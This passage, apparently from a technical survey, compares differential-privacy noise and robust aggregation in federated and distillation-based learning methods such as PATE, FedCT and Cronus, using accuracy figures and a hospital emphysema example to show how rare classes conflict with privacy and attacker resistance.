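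The usual way to get such a guarantee for a neural network is to limit each example's gradient and add noise during training. Shi and colleagues tried this with DS-FL on CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 10:

| Noise multiplier | ε | Accuracy | Training examples identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 59.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% |
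| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% |

Even a little noise stopped most of the attack, but it lowered accuracy by 10 points. By the time there was enough noise to bring ε down to 231, the model was nearly useless, and an ε that high still guarantees almost no privacy.

Chang and colleagues used the same kind of noise on SVHN with ε = 15.4. With 32 clients, Cronus reached 85.8% accuracy and FedAvg 65.7%. A client training alone without noise reached about 87%, so these clients had no reason to collaborate. But they evidently had examples of every class. A hospital that is missing classes and can reach only 20% alone might accept much more noise.

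Adding noise to votes lowers accuracy less, because small changes in the counts often don't change the winner. In PATE, an earlier method that inspired several of these, models trained on separate data vote on public examples, and a new model trains on the winning labels. Abourayya and colleagues' noisy version of PATE reached 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2 points lower than without noise. In their noisy version of FedCT, clients randomly change some of their labels before sending them. At ε = 0.1, its accuracy fell from 77% to 76% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 86% on SVHN. With noise, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 77% to 68% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 71% on SVHN.

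FedCT's ε of 0.1 depends on an estimate. To set the noise, Abourayya and colleagues needed to know how many of a client's 50,000 public labels could change if one private record changed. They tried 100 altered datasets and estimated about 3,000. If all 50,000 could change, ε would be 1.7. The figure for FedAvg is also doubtful. FedAvg's vulnerability on CIFAR-10 was still 0.70, but a total ε of 0.1 for each record would limit it to about 0.53. Perhaps the 0.1 applied to each round separately.

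Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Private Knowledge Distillation*, let private records vote directly, without a client model. Each record votes with its own label on the k public examples most similar to it, so no record can affect more than k of them. The server adds up the votes and adds noise. With C classes, the correct label survives with probability at least 1 − β if it leads by

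4k log(C/β) / ε

votes. For k = 1, ten classes, β = 5% and ε = 1, it needs a lead of about 21 votes. For ε = 0.1, it needs 212.

The method reached 82.1% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1. As with the ridge-regression sums, the vote totals don't depend on how the records are divided among clients, so missing classes do no extra harm. But a rare disease may not have enough records to produce the necessary lead in votes. The method also needs good features for measuring similarity, and clients have to trust whoever adds the noise, unless they add it themselves before sending anything. That version reached 78.2% with ε = 0.4.

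All these guarantees protect single records. A stricter version protects a client's entire dataset, hiding whether the client took part. This conflicts with learning a class that only one client has. Suppose only one hospital has emphysema cases, and without it the combined prediction for an emphysema X-ray would be "emphysema" 1% of the time. Under the stricter guarantee with ε = 1, adding that hospital could raise that share to at most 2.7%.

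### Dishonest and faulty clients

A client can also send false information, by mistake or to sabotage the others. When Chang and colleagues added one attacker to 16 honest clients training with FedAvg on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 11.3%.

In a method called Cronus, clients share predictions and the server combines them with a robust average instead of a plain one. For each public example, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most, removes the predictions furthest from the mean in that direction, and repeats. The error bound for this average doesn't grow with the number of values each client sends, and it holds as long as attackers are in the minority. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 80.1% to 78.0% with 15 attackers and 16 honest clients. Without an attack, however, Cronus was less accurate than FedAvg, which reached 88.4%.

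This protection relies on honest clients agreeing. In Chang and colleagues' tests they mostly agreed, because each could recognise all the classes. But if only one of ten hospitals has emphysema cases, its correct prediction is the outlier, and a robust average is likely to remove it.

Weighting clients by what they know keeps that prediction but lets attackers claim knowledge they don't have. Suppose the hospital with emphysema cases sees an X-ray of emphysema and assigns 95% probability to "emphysema" and 5% to "unknown", while the nine others assign 95% to "unknown". FedCC's weighting makes the combined prediction about 98% "emphysema". If one of the nine answers "fibrosis" with complete certainty, the combined prediction becomes 52% "fibrosis" and 47% "emphysema". An attacker could do more damage in UWA because the attacker supplies both the predictions and the density model that determines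 their weight.

The number of honest clients therefore matters less than the number of them that have seen the class. If four of 20 clients have cat pictures, four attackers who join can match their number on every picture of a cat, although they make up only a sixth of the 24 clients. If only one or two clients have seen the class, there may be no honest majority. The only hospital with emphysema cases might also have mislabelled them, and no other client could detect the error.

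A server with a few reliably labelled emphysema X-rays could use them to check a hospital's predictions. But it would have to see which hospital sent which prediction, and the kind of encryption Kanpak and colleagues use prevents the server from inspecting or comparing what clients send.
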